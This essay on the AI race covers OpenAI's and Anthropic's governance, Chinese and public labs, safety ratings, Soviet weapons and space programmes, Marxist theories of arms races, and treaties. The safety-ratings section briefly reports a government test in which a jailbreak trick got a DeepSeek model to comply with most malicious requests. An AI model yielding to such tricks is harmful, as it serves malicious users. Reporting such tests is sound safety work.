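OpenAI's restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation, a stake worth about $130 billion, with a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47 per cent.

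### Who controls OpenAI now

By the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held shares and share rights worth about $167 billion, which makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

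The Foundation has a financial stake in the company's growth. If halting a release cut the value of its $140.2 billion of shares by a tenth, it would lose $14 billion, about 340 times its grants for 2025. Delaware's conditions require the company's directors to ignore such losses in safety decisions, but most of them are also directors of the Foundation. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, finds that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors don't sit on both boards. They are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second such director.

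Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", because nobody could show that it had ever made the company act on its values. A year later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision is better evidence that the control is real, but cautious managers could have made it without a nonprofit above them.

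Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation's control comes from a special class of share, separate from its 26 per cent stake. It could sell the whole stake and still appoint the board. A sale would remove its financial interest in growth, though they raise the possibility as a risk that investors should know about. They also report that California is still investigating OpenAI.

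OpenAI filed for a public offering in June 2026 (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). It may list in 2027, and the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY have joined its boards (Dina, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, 2026).

OpenAI has also changed how it describes its purpose. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, notes that the mission statement no longer includes the word "safely". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, leaves out the promise to assist a safer project, though he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for such a project. But Delaware's conditions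 require the company to keep using the principles of its 2018 charter, which include the promise. It therefore still formally applies, though only OpenAI can decide when a rival has met its terms.

### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's founders made the company a public benefit corporation rather than a charity and created a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust holds a special class of share that carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect a growing number of directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that number depends on how much time has passed and how much money the company has raised.

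By the time of the public offering, the Trust elected four of the seven directors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders' special share gives them the vote on the other three. They keep this vote even if they give away 98 per cent of their shares, but the special share lapses if the group holding it includes fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Trust's share has no end date.

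| | OpenAI from 2019 | OpenAI from October 2025 | Anthropic from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | The Trust chooses four, the founders three |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| What goes to public purposes | Everything above the caps | The Foundation's 26% | A company fund with about 5% of the shares |

Anthropic's investors gave up nearly all control and still paid record sums, though Axios had thought the company's legal duty to balance profit against its mission might deter some of them. But OpenAI's investors wouldn't accept a limit on their returns. Lichtenberg notes that 41 per cent of companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of share, which usually means that founders keep most of the votes. Technology investors seem to care much less about who runs a company than about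 sharing fully in its growth. This gives critics of capital some support, because it suggests that investors' demand for returns constrains a company more than their votes do.

The Trust's members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. One seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks this membership makes the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and adds that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support.

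Anthropic's suppliers have another kind of leverage over it. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google owns 13.4 per cent, both in non-voting shares. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it and now also owns shares. Zinner explains that the suppliers' contracts set out when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment, but he finds no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

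Desmarais recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic refused on principle to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models. The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed a contract with the Department of War instead. This looks like a multipolar trap, in which a rival gains whatever a scrupulous company gives up, but the refusal cost Anthropic less than one would expect in such a trap. Some users left ChatGPT for Claude in protest, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing.

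### Who pays for Chinese developers

DeepSeek is the closest example of a frontier developer that could ignore investors. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, he said that money had never been a problem for the company, but that the American ban on exports of advanced chips was. He wasn't looking for outside investors at the time.

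DeepSeek developed models quickly without outside investors. In late 2024 it released V3, which scored close to GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests. OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months earlier. A month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, which reasoned about as well as OpenAI's first step-by-step reasoning model. This is some evidence against the prediction that laboratories without investors race less, but it doesn't refute it, since DeepSeek competed with commercial firms for engineers and chips, and its money came from trading profits.

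Moonshot AI has a more ordinary backer in Alibaba, which sells cloud computing and disclosed that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36 per cent of the company by early 2024. Moonshot releases its models' weights for free and sells access to hosted versions. Raschka ranked its Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models in December 2026, so Moonshot, which depended on investors, had by then overtaken the Chinese company that began without them.

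State institutes briefly led China's AI race. China's science ministry and the Beijing government backed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2018. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. After ChatGPT's release, private companies took the lead. Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao project, was also a founder of Z.ai. Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai in 2025, and the company sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Chinese governments have thus put public money into the race largely by buying stakes in companies that must also satisfy private shareholders.

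### Public and open projects

Two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, the best-known public model, in September 2025. They published its weights, training data and methods. They excluded text from websites that had opted out of AI training, even when the opt-out came after the text had been collected, and drew about 40 per cent of the data from languages other than English. They judged the larger version roughly equal to Meta's Llama 3, which was then more than a year old.

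Lack of computing power during training doesn't explain that gap. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and its makers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half as many as for Apertus, though V3 is a much stronger model and came out nine months earlier. DeepSeek's engineers had more practice at training large models, and this figure leaves out the computing used in their earlier experiments. They also didn't restrict their data as the Swiss did.

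The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, makes the OLMo models and publishes their data and code. In March 2025 it reported that its largest model beat GPT-4o mini, a cheap model OpenAI had released eight months earlier, on a set of academic tests. OpenAI's best models were well ahead of both. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia promised Ai2 and its partners $152 million over five years. Anthropic spent about $54 million a day on computing to develop future models in the first half of 2026, so the whole grant would pay for less than three days of that computing.

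Government programmes in the West have mostly been smaller still, or have aimed at something else. OpenEuroLLM, an EU project to build open models for European languages, began in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million shared among some 20 organisations. The National AI Research Resource, a US pilot scheme, gives university researchers access to computers and data rather than building frontier models. The Genesis Mission is more ambitious. The White House announced it in November 2025 to turn the energy department's supercomputers and data into a platform for AI in science. In his order, the president compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, so public ownership doesn't guarantee a relaxed pace.

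### Safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, information sharing and plans for controlling very powerful AI. A panel of outside experts then graded each company from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | Who owned or controlled it | Grade | Score |
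|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | Listed company | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | Elon Musk and private investors | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | Private investors and Chinese city funds | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | Listed company, controlled by its founder | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | Its founder and his hedge fund | D | 1.02 |
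| Alibaba | Listed company | D− | 0.98 |

The two companies whose legal form includes a public purpose ranked highest. But Google, which has no such purpose in its legal form, was close behind, and DeepSeek, which needed investors least, came second to last. The panel gave no company better than a D for its plans to control very powerful AI. The index relies heavily on what companies publish, which favours those used to explaining themselves to Western critics. It does not cover nonprofit laboratories such as Ai2.

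Tests of the models avoid some of this bias. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US commerce department, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common trick to get around the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American reference models. The US government has an interest in the result, but it is hard to attribute a gap this large to bias. A developer without investors can still neglect safeguards, particularly if its customers don't demand them and its government has other priorities.

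### Why public and nonprofit projects are slower

Public and nonprofit developers may not be racing because they have different aims, too little money, or no realistic chance of leading. How a laboratory responds to a larger budget can help distinguish these explanations. A laboratory with different aims would spend the money on the same kind of work, while one that lacked only money would use it to catch up. If a laboratory had no realistic chance of leading, more money would make little difference until it also had the people and the chips.

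OpenAI's history fits the second explanation. It had little money and said it had unusual aims, and it sought billions in funding as soon as its researchers saw that more computing power led to progress. Apertus fits the first better, since its makers had a powerful computer and used it to train a model on a thousand languages under a strict data policy. The third seems likely for the Beijing Academy, because much of the talent and money went to companies after 2022. Ai2 is harder to place. It has kept publishing everything, as its aims would suggest, but nobody has offered it enough money to test whether it would continue to do so at the frontier.

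Comparing today's nonprofits with today's companies also exaggerates how much the nonprofit form slows a developer down, because of a selection effect. Laboratories that want to lead can't afford to stay charities, so they become companies, and those that remain charities mostly never meant to lead. If Congress gave Ai2 $50 billion and told it to stay ahead of China, its legal form would probably not hold it back.

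A slow project isn't necessarily careful. A model two years behind the frontier needs fewer precautions because it can do less harm. The Swiss universities have not faced the decision OpenAI faced over GPT-6.1 Astra, so we don't know how they would make it.

### What open weights do to rivals

Open-weight models can speed up a race because anyone who downloads one starts where its maker finished. More developers can then compete, and in most formal models of the race, more competitors mean more danger. Rivals also respond to open releases. When DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

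They can also slow it down by making progress less profitable. In the earlier example of Fudenberg and Koh's model, with *α* (the profit growth a firm gets from its own progress) at 0.5 and *β* at 0.3, two firms could sustain pacing only if the yearly hazard was above 0.1, which is half of *α* − *β*. Suppose free models force prices down, so that *α* falls to 0.4 and the cutoff to 0.05. At a hazard of 0.08, joint pacing was worth 5 times current annual profit before the change, and racing was worth 5.56 times. After it, pacing is worth 4 times and racing 3.57 times, so the firms would prefer to pace.

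That calculation assumes that the free models don't catch up while the two firms go slowly. If they do, paying customers will leave. If this costs each firm a further 5 per cent of its profit a year, and only when the firms are pacing, then pacing is worth 3.33 and racing is once again the better choice. Cheap rivals just behind the leaders make the lead less profitable, but they also make it more costly to stop racing.

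Which effect is stronger depends partly on where the followers' progress comes from. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fake accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. If followers rely heavily on copying, a pause by the leaders would slow them too, and the leaders would lose fewer customers. If followers mostly do their own research, they would use the pause to close the gap, and no agreement could recall the weights they had already published.

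## Arms and technology races between non-capitalist states

The Soviet Union is a better test of the profit explanation than a nonprofit laboratory surrounded by companies. From about 1930 the state owned nearly all factories and laboratories, which had no private shareholders. If the need for profit leads developers to sacrifice safety for speed, Soviet engineers should seldom have done so.

### Deadlines without shareholders

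In 1960 the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach America, although many Americans believed it was far ahead. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded its missile forces, wanted to test a new one, the R-16, before 7 November, the anniversary of the revolution. On 23 October, with the rocket fuelled on its pad, engineers found a leak and electrical faults. Draining the tanks would have delayed the test by weeks, so they made repairs with the fuel on board while Nedelin sat nearby. The next evening the second-stage engine fired by itself and ignited the fuel below it. The fire killed at least 74 people, including Nedelin. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash and did not admit the truth until 1989.

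By 1967 the Soviet space programme had not flown a crew for two years, while the Americans had flown ten. Its leaders wanted a success in the revolution's fiftieth year, but their new Soyuz spacecraft had failed all three of its uncrewed tests. One craft blew itself up on the way down, another exploded on the launch pad, and the third came back with a hole in its heat shield. Vladimir Komarov still took off in Soyuz 1 on 23 April. A solar panel failed to open, the controllers ordered him home, and his main parachute did not come out. He was the first person to die during a spaceflight. Three more cosmonauts were due to follow him the next day in a craft with the same parachute fault.

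Three months earlier, on 27 January, a fire had killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in the Apollo 1 capsule during a ground rehearsal. NASA, the American space agency, was trying to meet President Kennedy's deadline of a Moon landing within the decade. It had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which almost anything burns fast, and the hatch opened inwards, so the pressure of the fire held it shut. A private company, North American Aviation, had built the capsule. A NASA review had criticised the company's work in 1965, but NASA had also rejected the company's original proposals for a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen and a hatch that opened outwards.

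Both countries then stopped flying crews for eighteen months or more. NASA published its findings within ten weeks, and senators questioned its managers in public. The Soviet government disclosed less. Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died in 1961 after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, but the government hid this until 1986, so Apollo's engineers could not learn from it.

These accidents show that managers can rush projects even without shareholders. Soviet managers answered to politicians who wanted a triumph by a certain date, much as executives answer to investors who want results every quarter. The accidents are too few to establish whether Soviet engineers took such risks as often as Western firms do.

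### Racing against a rival that had stopped

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, and the army destroyed its stocks. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. But according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme a few months earlier.

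Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that the government set up in the early 1970s and presented as civilian. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in the whole programme, including seven or eight standby factories that could together have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives a peak workforce of 25,000 to 32,000. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths officials blamed on bad meat.

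In an assurance game, a player whose rival has stopped does best to stop too. One explanation for the Soviet decision is that Soviet leaders didn't believe the Americans had stopped. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the KGB told weapons scientists that the American work was continuing. American agencies had encouraged this belief by using a double agent until 1971 to pass on false reports of a secret programme. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former officials that the deception did not affect the decision. But *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book he wrote with Zilinskas, allows that it may have strengthened a belief the Soviet side already held.

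Another explanation is that the Soviet Union was tempted to cheat. Zilinskas argues that the General Staff stood to gain an advantage from a weapon that adversaries did not know about and so could not defend against. In that case, the Soviet Union was in a prisoner's dilemma, and American restraint made cheating more attractive.

Neither explanation accounts for the scientists who asked for the programme. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering, and supposedly remarked that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov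 had done most to win over the leadership. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2020, when it built a product because investors wanted to see revenue. The left argues that whoever pays for research shapes it, and this holds even when a communist party is paying.

### The Soviet Union against China

The Soviet Union's main rival in all these cases was capitalist, so a Marxist can reply that capitalism forced the Soviets to race. The Soviet quarrel with China is a better test, because neither side had private investors.

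In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build nuclear weapons and promised it a sample bomb. It broke that promise in 1959 and withdrew its advisers the following year. The American Marxist Mike Davis thinks, in *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence* (1982), that the Soviet refusal to share the bomb did much to cause the split between the two countries. China carried on alone, through a famine that killed tens of millions. Its foreign minister, Chen Yi, said it should build the bomb even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers. China exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, a step that had taken the United States more than seven years.

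In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in a border river. According to a CIA memorandum quoted by Zilinskas, Soviet officials began to ask how others would react to a strike on China's atomic installations. Andrian Danilevich, a general who worked on Soviet strategy, recalled that the General Staff held three exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. Many former Soviet weapons scientists believed that China was the intended target of the Soviet biological weapons because its population was so large.

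Capitalism played some part in this rivalry. Mao decided in 1955 to build the bomb, after American nuclear threats in the Korean War and during a crisis over Taiwan. But American pressure doesn't explain why two communist states prepared for war with each other.

After China built the bomb, it did not try to match the Soviet arsenal. For decades it kept at most a few hundred warheads, while the Soviet Union had about 40,000 in 1986. A few bombs that might survive an attack were enough to deter one, so China lost little by being far behind. A simple multipolar trap would have forced it to keep up. Whether a country has to keep racing depends on how much it loses by falling behind, which varies by technology.

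### Thompson's exterminism and its critics

The historian E. P. Thompson, a leader of the British campaign against nuclear weapons, thought that Marxists had missed what the two blocs had in common. According to Thompson (1980), *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, the American and Soviet arsenals grew from 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons in 1960 to 14,200 in 1979, although each side could already have destroyed the other around 1960. He found that this growth did not follow changes in diplomatic relations. Weapons take ten years or more to develop, so laboratories and ministries had started work on them long before the crises that politicians used to justify them. He says that NATO began planning its new missiles for Europe before anyone had heard of the Soviet missile they were supposed to counter. One motive for a £1,000 million British warhead programme was to keep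 the scientists at the Aldermaston weapons laboratory occupied.

Profit plays a part in Thompson's explanation of the tendency he calls "exterminism". American arms companies lobbied hard and the state guaranteed their returns. But the Soviet Union had no such companies, and he compares it to a badly run university in which the engineering department has packed every committee and taken most of the research money. He concludes that extermination does not need the profit motive, "although it helps", and that ideology and bureaucratic inertia help more.

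This sounds like Moloch, since nobody plans the result. But Thompson adds that rulers on both sides came to need the rivalry, because it justified their privileges and helped them silence critics. Unlike the players in a coordination failure, they benefited from the arms race as long as it didn't end in war.

Several writers answered Thompson in the collection *Exterminism and Cold War* (1982). Davis objects that Thompson gives the arms race small, scattered causes but then describes it as a force that fills the whole of society. He also argues that inertia would not explain why American presidents threatened to use nuclear weapons over Korea, Cuba and Vietnam in particular. In his view, the United States kept its nuclear lead so that it could fight revolutions in poor countries without Soviet interference, which he calls "extended deterrence". This would give a purpose to a stockpile that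 looks absurdly large for defence.

In *The USSR and the Arms Race*, the Soviet dissident brothers Roy and Zhores Medvedev denied that the blocs were alike. They argued that Soviet arms workers and factory directors did not fear for their jobs if peace came, and that weapons scientists would have welcomed civilian work that brought them public honour. They also argued that the arms industry remained subordinate and had never controlled long-term strategy. The biological programme, which was still secret when they wrote, is evidence against their view. Zilinskas quotes a Soviet analyst who recalled that the Politburo, the country's highest decision-making body, exercised "essentially no political oversight" over the building of forces under Brezhnev.

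Non-Marxists objected too. Herf (1983) insists that real political conflicts drove the arms race, and that the Soviet build-up in Europe took place while NATO was doing nothing comparable. After the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, Fred Halliday, in *A Reply to Edward Thompson*, argued that the Cold War came from the difference between two social systems and ended because one of them won. Halliday's argument explains the end of the US-Soviet conflict better than Thompson's appeal to inertia does, but it explains the Soviet confrontation with China badly, because those two systems were much alike.

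### Cliff's state capitalism

Some Marxists accepted that the Soviet Union raced and concluded that it must have been capitalist. The fullest version of this argument is *The Nature of Stalinist Russia* (1948) by Tony Cliff, a Trotskyist who later led Britain's Socialist Workers Party. Cliff begins with Marx's law of value, which holds that where independent producers compete, prices determine how much of society's labour goes into each product. If shoes are scarce, their price rises and making them becomes more profitable, so capital moves into shoemaking. In Russia, Cliff observes, a shortage raised the price of shoes but not their output, because the state owned all the factories and had already set how much they would produce. Soviet factories also did not have to buy better machines to beat one another, so the country worked like the inside of one large company.

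That company had competitors abroad. Russia sold little on world markets, so it competed mainly in armaments, and Cliff argues that this had the same effect as competing in price. Suppose that two states each produce 100 units a year, and that every 3 units they invest add 1 to annual output. One invests 30 per cent of its output and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other invests 10 per cent and grows by 3.3 per cent. After ten years they produce 259 and 139 units. If the first spends a tenth of its output on arms, the second must spend nearly a fifth to match it. Even if the second state's rulers only wanted to be left alone, they would have to make their people consume less and invest more to keep up, although the state has no shareholders. Stalin said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up or be crushed.

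Chris Harman, a member of Cliff's party, used this argument against Thompson. In *Marxism and the Missiles*, Harman (1980) calls the USSR "USSR Ltd" and says that the possibility of a new weapon on one side compels the other to develop it. He sees this as Marx's coercive law of competition, applied to missiles instead of machines.

Rival Trotskyists objected to Cliff's theory. Fifth International's *The crisis of Stalinism and the theory of state capitalism* argues that it is odd to call an economy capitalist when, by Cliff's own account, capitalism's central law does not operate inside it. States also competed in arms long before capitalism, as Athens and Sparta did, so such competition does not by itself make a state capitalist. A defender of Cliff could reply that ancient rivals fought with whatever surplus they had, whereas modern ones must keep raising productivity. But industrial weapons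 would create that need between any two industrial states, whatever their economies were like. The Soviet biological weapons programme also fits Cliff's theory poorly. Leitenberg dates its start to 1928, when no other country had one, and its great expansion came just after the main rival had given up its own.

Cliff predicted that if one state ruled the whole world, no outside competitor would force it to accumulate. It would still exploit its workers, but it would no longer be capitalist. Alexander came to nearly the same conclusion when he argued that only a single gardener, with no rivals left, could escape Moloch. Both thought that the compulsion comes from having rivals, though Cliff expected such a state to resemble a slave economy and Alexander hoped for a benevolent superintelligence. Other Marxists disagree. According to *Walter Daum*, Fifth International's review of Daum's book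 on Stalinism, Daum traces the drive to accumulate to class struggle instead of competition between capitals. On that view, even a world state would be driven to accumulate.

Cliff therefore keeps the word "capitalism" but drops private owners, investors and profit from the explanation, and these were most of what distinguished the left's account from the coordination account. This also weakens the case for nationalisation, which many on the left favour. If military rivalry makes a state behave like a firm, a government that nationalised its AI companies would still race against other governments. Cliff adds to Moloch a class that gives the orders and another that bears the burden. Harman and Thompson disagreed more about who could stop the arms race than about how it worked. Harman concluded that a movement against the bomb must grow out of workers' struggles over wages and public services,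 while Thompson wanted an alliance of everyone from churches to trade unions.

The Soviet and Chinese cases refute the claim that a dangerous race requires private profit, but they don't show that profit makes no difference. As Cliff's example of shoes illustrates, the Soviet state raced mainly where a foreign rival threatened it, whereas capitalist firms compete to improve almost everything they sell. In computing, a field with a huge civilian market, the Soviet government decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's machines. The graphics chips used to develop modern AI came from the video game market, which Soviet planners had little reason to serve. A world without private capital might well have reached powerful AI later. But AI is now a weapon as well as a product, so removing private profit would still leave the pressure of military rivalry.

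### Treaties between unlike systems

If the difference between social systems caused the arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union should have found it especially hard to agree. But in 1963 they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests above ground and under water, and China denounced it. That summer Kennedy had his envoy sound out Khrushchev about stopping China's bomb program, though Khrushchev would not discuss it. In 1967 the two superpowers signed a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and they later made stricter agreements.

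| Agreement | What it limited | How each side could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Missile defences, 1972 | Two defence sites each | Satellites | Both mostly complied. The Americans spotted a forbidden Soviet radar in 1983, and the Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 |
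| SALT I, 1972 | Numbers of missile launchers | Satellites | Both put more warheads on each missile |
| Medium-range missiles, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 |

The two sides mostly kept to limits that the other could check. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a side benefits from cheating when its rival is slow to notice. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew for almost eighteen years before a defector gave Western governments a detailed account of it in 1989. The British draft of the treaty banning such weapons provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them. Inspections under the 1987 missile treaty ended in 2001, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty, accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

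SALT I also supports Thompson's argument. He says American strategists accepted its ceiling on missiles because they already knew how to get round it by fitting several warheads to each one. The Soviet Union had done the same by 1975, which shows that a limit on the wrong quantity can redirect a race without slowing it.

These treaties are good evidence for the coordination account, because rivals with opposed economies and ideologies could restrain themselves when each could see what the other was doing. But the negotiators were governments, which could bind everyone who built such weapons in their own countries, whereas no single AI company can bind its competitors.

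### Who can stop a state

A state that is the only funder of its programme can end its part in a race with one decision. Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme by announcement. After the first Moon landing, NASA's budget fell, and in 1970 the agency cancelled three later landings. The Soviet Union abandoned its own Moon rocket in 1974, after four failed launches. Private races don't end this way because no single investor funds them, and if one withdraws, another may take its place.

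The paymaster also has to know what is going on and be willing to act. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide about using nuclear weapons, and that he left military decisions to his defence minister. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the biological programme. According to Leitenberg, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev denied that it existed. Yeltsin promised in 1992 to abolish it but left the officers who ran it in their posts, and in 2016 Zilinskas described the military laboratories as still closed to outsiders.

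A government can inspect, tax or shut down a company that races. When the state is the developer, it has to police itself. The families in Sverdlovsk, for example, had no independent court or newspaper to turn to. Nationalising a laboratory could therefore remove its regulator, unless people outside the programme can demand answers, as Congress did from NASA in 1967.

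## Beliefs about AGI, ideology and status

Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 after his advisers told him the weapons had little military value. The people who started the AI race thought the opposite about AGI, and some of them believed that whoever controlled it could rule the world. Such beliefs can make people race even without a need for profit or a game that rewards racing, and these beliefs can change while the owners, the rivals and the technology stay the same.

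### What OpenAI's founders wrote to one another

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, accusing Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity he had helped to fund into a business. The case made years of private messages public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, along with others that OpenAI released itself.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google had better do it first. In the assurance game, a developer who sees no chance of the others slowing down should race, however much he fears the outcome. The belief that nobody can stop AI is still common. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Coaching the Creators*, an executive coach to AI developers argues that the data and computing power now available make some form of powerful AI inevitable.

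Musk particularly feared one rival, Demis Hassabis, whose laboratory, DeepMind, Google had bought in 2014. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports Musk's account that Google's co-founder Larry Page said it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity so long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* (2026) reports that Musk wanted to call the new laboratory Freemind, to contrast it with DeepMind. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a 2018 message in which Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, told Musk that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down".

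The founders soon feared one another too. In 2017 they were planning a for-profit company to pay for bigger computers, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that it therefore made no sense to create a structure that would let him become the dictator. Musk stopped his funding and left the board in 2018. When he started xAI in 2023, he said that AGI seemed certain to come and that he could "either be a spectator or a participant", as Fortune (2023) reported.

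Distrust has therefore added developers to the race. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI to keep Google from winning, and Musk, Sutskever and the founders of Anthropic later left it to start rival companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, danger usually rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and distrust among these founders increased both.

Money also mattered. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) quotes Brockman's 2017 journal, in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" His stake is now worth almost $30 billion. He testified that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026) reports that he had earlier admitted that becoming a billionaire "definitely mattered".

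A defendant has reason to play down his interest in money, so the 2017 email to Musk is better evidence. In it, Sutskever and Brockman, who feared an AGI dictatorship, admitted that they had not pressed him on who would control AGI because they expected their shares to make them rich.

Brockman also understood the case against winning regardless of the risk. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should be unwilling to destroy the world in a close race. A player in an assurance game sees the payoffs the same way. OpenAI's promise to assist a safer project, published that April, follows from the same view.

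The court that heard Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not decide whether the company had betrayed its mission. Musk had asked the court to direct $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims, including one against Microsoft. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jury answered only questions about the time limit and that Musk announced an appeal. It also reports that OpenAI's lawyers said the company had restructured to compete with Google DeepMind.

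Musk's conduct weakened his case against the profit motive. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he testified that humanity's only protection was to keep AI away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company.

### AGI as an ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the founders' beliefs belong to a wider ideology. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) calls it TESCREAL, after the initials of seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements hold that people should surpass human limits through technology, prepare for superhuman AI, spread through space, reason better, do the most good they can and care about the distant future.

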